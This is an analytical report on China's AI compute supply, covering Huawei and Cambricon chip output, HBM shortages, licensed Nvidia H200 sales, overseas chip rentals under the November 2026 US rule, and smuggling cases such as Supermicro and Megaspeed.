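A processor has to wait if data reaches it too slowly. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token. A model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, requires reading 100 gigabytes each time. A chip with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second can do this at most 40 times a second, and one with 1.6 terabytes a second only 16 times. When the chip serves many users at once, one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them. Processing the question requires less bandwidth, because the chip can process all of its tokens together.

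High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies connected to the processor by thousands of tiny wires, which let it move data quickly. Stacking dies is hard because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 95% chance of working, about 66% of eight-layer stacks will work (0.95⁸). At 85% per layer, about 27% will.

About 20% to 30% of the HBM3E chips made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, are usable, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. HBM3E is an advanced version of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed these figures on 28 October from Reuters, which got them from two people familiar with the matter. CXMT planned to begin limited production within two months. In testing, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

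Until now, Huawei has relied mostly on foreign HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024, and some more has arrived through smugglers. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year shows how much depends on where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
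|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese firms can supply | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips would use Chinese HBM. The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor, but Huawei gave the 950PR slower memory and intended it for reading prompts, where bandwidth matters least. This lets Huawei make more chips, but half of its output is now badly suited to generating answers.

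Even the 240,000 figure looks optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Epoch assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, so HBM that CXMT starts making in December can't go into a chip sold in 2026.

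The processors look easier to supply. Huawei needs about 2.1 million dies for the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table. At 50 good dies per wafer, that requires about 43,000 wafers. Even if China can make only 20,000 advanced wafers a month, this is roughly two months of production. At a 20% yield, production would take nearly four months.

While some consider memory the main constraint, Nikkei's sources called the shortage of advanced chip capacity a key bottleneck, and it certainly affects smaller companies. Chinese authorities help decide how much capacity each designer gets, and Huawei gets priority over Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit. The same production lines also have to make phone processors. A company like Cambricon can therefore be short of wafers while Huawei has wafers but too little memory to go with them.

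The shortage has already pushed up prices. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies raised theirs by 20% to 50% in September, according to Popa. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that in early December Huawei told possible buyers of a future chip, the Ascend 960DT, to find their own HBM. Huawei's researchers plan to present a memory design at a conference in February, with an interface twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard, but the design is still far from production.

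### Packaging

China is stronger in packaging. Western and Asian chip companies have sent assembly work to Chinese firms such as JCET for decades, and most of the machines for the newest bonding methods fall outside American export controls. Huawei depends on this strength because it plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so Epoch AI concluded that most of the improvement must come from larger dies or more dies per package.

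Both methods increase manufacturing losses. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, and a package with more components has more parts that can fail. If one part fails, the company may have to throw away the good processors and scarce HBM packaged with it.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one processor die on another, an approach it calls LogicFolding. It is trying this first on phone chips, because they are small and run cool. If 70% of the phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two working dies. For stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies made to the same standard, the figure is about 1%. Testing the dies before bonding them avoids some of this waste, but not every bonding method allows it. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to ship a stacked chip with much denser circuits.

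### Clusters and software

A company can compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, each capable of 752 trillion operations a second, for a total of about 289,000 trillion. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 B200s, each capable of 2,250 trillion, for a total of 162,000 trillion. On paper, Huawei's system is nearly 80% more powerful, but it uses over five times as many chips, takes up 16 racks and has many more parts that can break.

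Communication between chips is harder in larger systems. All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can send data to one another at full speed simultaneously, as can those in the CloudMatrix 384. Huawei's new SuperPoD connects 8,192 chips, too many for this. Data moving between distant chips has to share links that can become congested, so the software must assign tasks that exchange a lot of data to nearby chips. Epoch AI considers large systems the area in which Huawei competes best, but notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge the SuperPoD.

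Clusters also don't ease the chip shortage, since each SuperPoD uses 8,192 chips. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei produced twice as many chips as most analysts expect, it could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027. Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks in the same period.

Huawei's software, CANN, is another weakness. Developers have complained that it crashes often and is poorly documented, while Nvidia has refined CUDA for over fifteen years. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But iFlytek said in January 2024 that it had trained a language model entirely on Chinese hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reported that the delivery company Meituan has claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese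 chips.

Running finished models is easier than training them, and Huawei has made real progress at it. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that the model and Huawei's Ascend chips could be tuned to each other, and DeepSeek runs its own service on Ascend chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that the Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. Using Ascend chips to serve customers frees Nvidia chips for training, which matters for a strategy of winning on deployment.

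Satellite images give the best view of what Huawei has installed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to track the cooling towers, construction work and parked cars at one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch estimates that by August 2026 the site held 81,000 H100-equivalents, double the figure in May, and that its computers drew 170 megawatts. In November it put this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Google site on Epoch's list of record holders reached 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, two years before Horinger. Chinese companies can still train a model across several sites, or on Nvidia chips elsewhere, so their models needn't be two years behind.

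### Output against plans

Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PR chips in 2026, according to insiders cited by Reuters (RTHK, 2026). That figure excludes the rest of the 950 series. Mass production was due to start in April, with ByteDance and Alibaba among the expected buyers. Huawei hasn't published how many it has shipped. Epoch's table uses the same planned figure, so it doesn't show whether Huawei met the plan.

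Huawei's plan had grown. In September 2025, people familiar with the company expected it to sell 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Epoch's figure of 1.5 million chips would require about 3 million dies, at two per chip.

Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips, aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, Bloomberg reported. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* put the 2025 figure at about 142,000. Only about 20% of Cambricon's dies were working at the time. When investors asked Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, about shipments in October 2026, he declined to give any numbers, according to *明年芯片出货超100万颗？* (可, 2026) ("More than a million chips next year?").

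Cambricon's accounts suggest that it will miss the target. Its revenue in the first nine months was 107% higher than a year earlier, but going from 142,000 chips to 500,000 would be a rise of about 250%. If revenue per chip has stayed the same, the company is on course to sell about 300,000 chips this year, or fewer if September's price rises increased revenue per chip. But it held 11.7 billion yuan of inventory at the end of September, more than twice as much as at the start of the year. Some of that could become chips later, though Cambricon had already written down part of it because the raw materials were getting old.

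Chinese suppliers have still gained a lot of market share at home, reaching 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Bernstein Research estimates that Nvidia alone had 66% a year earlier. This is a success for Chinese chipmakers, but market share is a bad measure of supply because theirs rises whenever Washington or Beijing blocks a sale by Nvidia, even if they make no more chips.

### Comparison with Nvidia

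Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion operations a second in a low-precision number format suited to running models, and the Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion. The ratio is nearly 7 to 1, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about 17.5 to 1 in 2027. The gap is smaller per dollar. If a 950DT costs $20,000, which is a guess, and a B300 costs $40,000, then Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which is often more important when a model is writing answers.

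Huawei makes fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its chips are weaker. Epoch accounts for both differences by measuring production in H100-equivalents. It estimates 880,000 for Huawei in 2026 and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, the share could be as high as 6%.

McGuire had arrived at almost the same figure a year earlier. He estimated that Huawei would make 4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and Anthropic quoted his 4% figure. That estimate was deliberately generous, assuming that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his middle case, the shares are under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

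Both calculations use published chip specifications and reported plans rather than counts of finished chips, and McGuire was also arguing for keeping the export controls. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures, because Huawei could make three times as many chips as Epoch estimates and still have only about an eighth of Nvidia's output.

The share could fall before it rises, because the stockpile of foreign HBM is nearly gone. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch, though the reasons would change. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 to 1. By 2028 CXMT should have narrowed the HBM gap to 11 to 1, but Nvidia's chips should by then have 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte,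 so the combined gap would still be about 100 to 1.

In an optimistic forecast for 2030, China starts eighteen times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be enough to run many factories and chatbots, but Nvidia should pass that level in 2026.

### Whether export controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls say they have given China's chip industry the customers it lacked. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI chips, and Chinese designers normally had their chips made by TSMC or Samsung. "Now all these Chinese chip developers have turned to domestic manufacturing partners," an executive told Nikkei. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) described the result as a captive market, in which SMIC was running at 93.7% of capacity and told its customers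 to expect higher prices. By the third quarter, SMIC was running at 97.3% of capacity, according to *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) ("SMIC earns 2.85 billion yuan").

Chinese state media make the same argument with some pride. Zhang (2026) wrote in the Global Times article *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* that tighter American controls were accelerating the drive for self-sufficiency, and cited a 613% rise in CXMT's quarterly revenue. Part of that rise came from higher prices during a worldwide memory shortage that has little to do with AI chips or American policy.

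Defenders of the controls reply that the drive began earlier, with the 2014 plans that Chan described. The national AI plan of 2017 also named hardware as a weak point. Large state funds followed, and SMIC received a good deal of the money. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the controls on AI chips.

China's effort to make its own AI chips began before the export controls, but the controls may still have sped it up. They almost certainly increased demand for Chinese chips, since ByteDance and Alibaba had little reason to put up with Huawei's CANN software while they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted. Complaints and bug reports from these companies should also improve the software.

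On the supply side, the controls have held Chinese chipmakers back. Because of them, SMIC prints its finest layers several times over, some of its machines may stand idle, and Huawei is running out of HBM. Blablová and Rahman found in mid-2025 that Chinese chips had narrowed the gap in computing power from about tenfold to threefold since 2018. But the chip that narrowed it to threefold, Huawei's 910C, used dies from TSMC, and Huawei's next chip was slower because the company had to rely on SMIC. By the end of 2026, Huawei was asking customers to supply their own memory, although Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a company executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American curbs.

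A Global Times article also weakens the case for relaxing the controls. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quoted industry observers who consider the switch to Chinese chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or loosens the rules. If they are right, selling China more chips and tools wouldn't end its effort to build its own, and would add to its supply in the meantime.

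US export controls have probably sped up the move to Chinese suppliers while slowing growth in those suppliers' output. Through at least 2028, the suppliers' loss of output looks much larger than their gain from loyal customers. The balance could change in the 2030s if Chinese EUV machines, better HBM and stacked processors all become available, because China would then have a complete chip industry that American rules could no longer restrict.

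## American chips bought under licence or rented abroad

American chips make up for part of what Chinese factories can't supply. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally buy certain weakened or older chips and install them in China, or rent the newest ones abroad. Renting has probably given them several times as much computing power as buying the H200, the chip most argued over in the debate about sales.

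### Licensed sales

American limits on AI chips mainly concern how fast a chip calculates. When BIS tightened them in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits. The H20 does about 15% as many operations a second as an H100, but its memory bandwidth, 4 terabytes a second, is slightly higher. It is therefore poor for training models but quite good for running them.

In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which in practice was a ban. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. By then Chinese officials were questioning the H20's security and discouraging companies from buying it, and Nvidia did not get the large orders it had hoped for.

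The H200 is much stronger. It calculates as fast as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, and it has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers in China" if the United States received 25% of the sales, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). In January 2026 BIS issued a rule covering the H200 and a similar AMD chip, the MI325X.

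The January rule limits how many chips a company can sell. Exporters have to show that the sales won't leave American customers short, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. The buyer must also vet its customers so that blacklisted companies and foreign militaries can't use the chips remotely (law firm Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026).

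Export licences are normally confidential, but in November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish these. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) gives the totals. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868. The approved chips provide at least as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

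EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

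These licences cover 572,000 chips, about two-thirds of the total. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests a cap on how many chips one supplier could sell to one customer. Nvidia had asked to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD together account for 31% of the approved chips. All four are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after BIS had approved their licences. Chris McGuire, whose estimates of Huawei's output are in the last section, called their share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. Every application listed the risk of diversion (sending the chips on to a forbidden buyer) as "low", and some named companies that Mast suspects of being fronts for smugglers.

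Far fewer chips were delivered than approved. A BIS table dated 11 May lists the licences as "approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips in China for the quarter that ended in October. Assuming $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, or fewer if the figure includes whole servers. This excludes any deliveries by AMD.

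Nvidia may not ship many more H200 chips to China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) ("Nvidia stops selling H200 chips to China") reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November that the company would stop shipping the chips to China and had left them out of its forecast.

Beijing is partly responsible for the low number. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told CNBC that sales were limited because Beijing hadn't authorised imports. Because it had earlier let Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance buy chips, it probably allowed some orders and held up the rest.

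### How renting works

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters in China, even if the chips are going to a third country. The law firm Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* describes this as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from setting up their own servers abroad. So Nvidia couldn't sell ByteDance its best chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

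A Chinese company could still rent American chips that it could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian or Singaporean company could therefore buy the chips lawfully and let a Chinese company use them remotely.

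In a typical arrangement, the local company buys the servers, installs them and signs a contract with the Chinese tenant. The tenant's engineers copy their training text and software to the site, then start and monitor the training run from their own offices. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the tenant downloads the model's weights when training ends. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters is a file of 200 gigabytes, which an ordinary business connection of one gigabit a second could carry to Beijing in under half an hour.

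ByteDance's reported deal with Aolani Cloud involves about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Each B200 does 2.25 times as many operations a second as an H100, so the cluster is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That matches Epoch AI's August estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger. If ByteDance can use all these chips, a single rental contract gives it as much computing power as one of the biggest sites in China, and about as much as all the H200s that Nvidia appears to have delivered there.

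At 40% efficiency, the cluster could train the 100-billion-parameter model from the start of this report in about two days. In three months it could do 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a model that needs 40 times as much computation.

Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware before its deal with ByteDance, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and the new equipment cost more than $2.5 billion. That 25-fold expansion to serve one customer makes Aolani closer to a contractor for ByteDance than to an ordinary cloud provider. Alibaba has also reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asia.

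### How much compute Chinese companies rent

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that remote access provides a quarter of China's AI compute, according to the commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates imply a total of about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that total includes rented chips, they account for about 500,000 of it. If it covers only chips inside China, there would have to be about 670,000 rented ones in addition to make up a quarter of the whole.

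The Aolani deal accounts for only 81,000. An analyst who counts only the deals with published chip numbers will therefore get a far lower figure than one who estimates the whole market. The range is hard to narrow because data centre operators don't publish the names of their tenants. One alternative is to count the chips that go to Malaysia and Singapore and guess what share serves Chinese customers, but some of those chips may have been smuggled on to China, and the analyst would then wrongly count them as rented.

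Announced capacity may also exceed working capacity, since a data centre may take a year or more to install everything in its contract. And it isn't obvious what should count as China's compute. ByteDance could use chips in Malaysia to train a model for Chinese customers, or to choose videos for TikTok users in Brazil. The quarter is a reasonable estimate, but half or twice that wouldn't be surprising.

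### The November 2026 rule

The US government acted against the renting of American chips abroad with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence.

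"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For one chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of 16,000. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, or 333 B200s. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia is 108 times the limit. A laboratory that rented 750 H100s, just within the limit, would take almost eight months to complete a training run that Aolani's cluster could finish in two days.

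Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The main dates are:

- 19 November 2026: both licence requirements take effect, with 30 days' grace for some shipments already on their way.
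- 19 January 2027: the public comment period ends.
- 17 February 2027: the 90 days run out for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers. To continue, they need a licence by then.

The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in certain countries. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration introduced in its last days and the government never enforced.

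*The China syndrome* criticises the rule for controlling the hardware but not the renting of it. BIS tells data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, but the requirement depends on what an exporter knows about the people a foreign data centre will serve, and a renter can hide behind a shell company. The commentary recommends that Congress require cloud providers to verify their customers under a formal standard.

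Another gap is that sites count together towards the limit only if they are "linked", meaning that they share work over a network, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites without anyone needing a licence. That would be little use for training one large model, but it would be enough to run models for customers. The rule also exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and videos. ByteDance does a lot of this computing, and an inspector might struggle to tell whether it was also using the same chips to train a language model.

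The rule covers overseas data centres, so it seems to leave out Chinese customers who rent chips inside the United States. Data centres that ignore the February deadline face the threat of "future export restrictions". That would worry a company that already has all the chips it needs less than one that wants Nvidia's next chips.

BIS will also judge licence applications case by case, as it did with the H200, when it approved a quarter of the chips requested. The rule's effect therefore depends on how willing officials are to refuse. BIS announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce may have held back to avoid a "blow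 up" with Beijing, according to Didi Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, 2026).

Companies have a different complaint, about how the rule treats past rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of those rentals "contestable". Data centres that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions may now worry that the government will treat their old contracts as violations.

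### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips and punish people who provide that access without one, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. BIS could then regulate rentals without having to find an export or a change of use. But the bill wouldn't require BIS to act, and passing it wouldn't by itself end any rental contract.

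The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a version in the Senate, which had not passed it by early December. Supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill.

The Senate's fairly narrow text covers cloud infrastructure, where the customer rents raw computing power, and applies to customers from China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends keeping some of the text's definitions and changing others. Companies will find ways around definitions that are too narrow, but overly broad ones could lead BIS to regulate ordinary online software that poses little risk.

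### The dispute over selling

One argument for selling chips to China is the revenue. At $30,000 each, the 3.4 million chips in the applications would bring in about $100 billion, of which the US government would get about $25 billion. Actual sales have been much smaller. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed chips was 2% of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, and the government's 25% share would be $600 million. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, called the shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

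Nvidia and some American officials argue that selling American chips to Chinese developers keeps them dependent on those chips. They say that developers who can buy the chips will keep writing software for them, and that Huawei will then miss out on the customers, revenue and bug reports it needs to catch up. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips after a training run on Huawei's failed, which suggests the argument has some merit.

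However, the argument only works if American chips replace Chinese ones, and at present they mostly don't. Huawei has more demand than it can meet, so it loses little when its customers also buy from Nvidia. Beijing can also restrict imports whenever they threaten its own chipmakers, and seems to have done so. An H200 sold to China therefore mostly adds to the country's supply of chips.

Opponents of the sales similarly argue that the United States would be selling China what it lacks most. Sales that are small for Nvidia can still matter a good deal to a Chinese laboratory. The roughly 80,000 H200s that Nvidia appears to have delivered would be only about 1% of the chips it makes in 2026, but they equal 9% of Huawei's output in H100-equivalents.

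The House committee also argues that every H200 for China uses memory and packaging capacity that American customers want. BIS's conditions are supposed to prevent this, but an exporter's promise that no American order will suffer is hard to check because the H200 draws on the same scarce memory and packaging lines as other AI chips. The effect on American buyers must be tiny at 80,000 chips, but it wouldn't be at 3.4 million.

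The committee supports the SCALE Act, a bill that would tie the limit on exports to what China can already make in quantity. This makes sense if the aim is to keep China dependent on American chips. Once Huawei can mass-produce a chip as good as the H200, selling H200s would take customers from Huawei while adding little to what China can do. Selling them before then would mostly supply China with chips it can't yet make in quantity.

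Renting out chips gives Washington more control than selling them, because it can try to cut off a data centre in Malaysia within 90 days but can't recall a chip that is already in China. The delays that Z.ai and Moonshot reportedly fear suggest that losing access would hurt Chinese companies, and are better evidence of their dependence on American chips than anything in the H200 programme. But the prospect of such delays also gives Chinese companies a strong reason not to depend on American chips again, and each new restriction strengthens that reason.

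## Smuggled chips and China's total supply of computing power

By the end of 2025, smugglers may have brought as much American computing power into China as chip companies had sold there legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's computing power. The true figure could be less than half that or more than twice as much, because analysts have to work from court cases, journalism and a guess about how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

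### From a lawful sale to a buyer in China

American prosecutors describe a similar route in several cases. A front company in South-East Asia orders servers from an American manufacturer and says they are for its own data centres. The order looks ordinary because the region is buying huge numbers of chips, but brokers already have a customer in China. When the servers arrive, a shipping firm repackages them and sends them to China, while the paperwork still names the front company as the final user.

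The scheme works because export controls rely heavily on what the buyer declares at the time of sale. A manufacturer knows where it delivered a server, but usually has to send someone to check whether it is still there.

Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the profits are large. One dealer on Epoch's list sold about $50 million of hardware for $103 million. Selling the chips isn't a crime in China, so dealers there can advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

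Orders of a few hundred chips are of little use for training a large model. A training run that takes 17 days on 10,000 H100s would take about 19 months on 300. But a few hundred chips can run a finished model for customers, and some buyers get far more. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria called it an open question how well other engineers can repair them.

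### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the company's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The charges appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which does not name Supermicro.

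Prosecutors allege that the men directed a South-East Asian company, "Company-1", to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly put them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, a figure that news reports often give as the value of the servers smuggled. Prosecutors allege that "most" of them went to China, which would mean at least $1.25 billion worth. The only specific amount they give is for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same rate, $510 million comes to about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The computing power smuggled in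 this case could therefore be anywhere from about a third to nearly twice that of a site like Huawei's at Horinger.

The alleged cover-up shows why inspections can fail. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants set out thousands of non-working dummy servers for Supermicro's auditors to count in August 2025. Some of the dummies later stood in a warehouse that the Commerce Department was due to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies.

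Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export-control laws. His plea is good evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its checks.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore, founded in 2023, with data centres across South-East Asia. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the remaining 50,000 appear to be newer B200s, so Epoch AI counts the 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

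Chips missing from a count are not necessarily in China. They could have been in transit, in storage, at a site the inspectors didn't visit, or with another buyer in the region. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

Megaspeed's internal records suggest that it did have a large rental business. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. That total mixes deposits, loans and overlapping deals, so it isn't revenue. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company that Alibaba owns, was a frequent customer. One entry is a $547 million purchase of 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and another is a $445 million agreement with Apex for 2,248 "computing modules". The matching server and module counts suggest that Megaspeed bought the servers to rent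 to Alibaba, which was generally legal at the time.

In July 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded an $804 million order for 249 systems with Nvidia's GB300 chips, a month after Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list. The supplier was Aivres, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on an American blacklist. If Aivres delivered the systems, Nvidia's list did not prevent the sale. Reuters couldn't establish which orders the suppliers fulfilled, who used the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the necessary American licences.

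The official investigation has been slow:

- 2024: The Commerce Department starts investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations.
- May 2025: Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company.
- June 2025: Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed. American agents and Singaporean police inspect its premises and interview Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later takes the lead in a criminal investigation.
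- November 2026: BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex, to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.
- December 2026: Prosecutors announce charges against a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who they say bought servers on Megaspeed's behalf.

Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and the government has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to *US investigates Nvidia partner Megaspeed over China spy suspicions*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

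American intelligence agencies are also investigating whether she had ties to China's Ministry of State Security. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that she was probably an "asset", someone who shared information, rather than a trained spy. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Reuters had not verified the allegations and could not reach her. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which cites the Associated Press, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports of an affair with her, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later after President Trump intervened.

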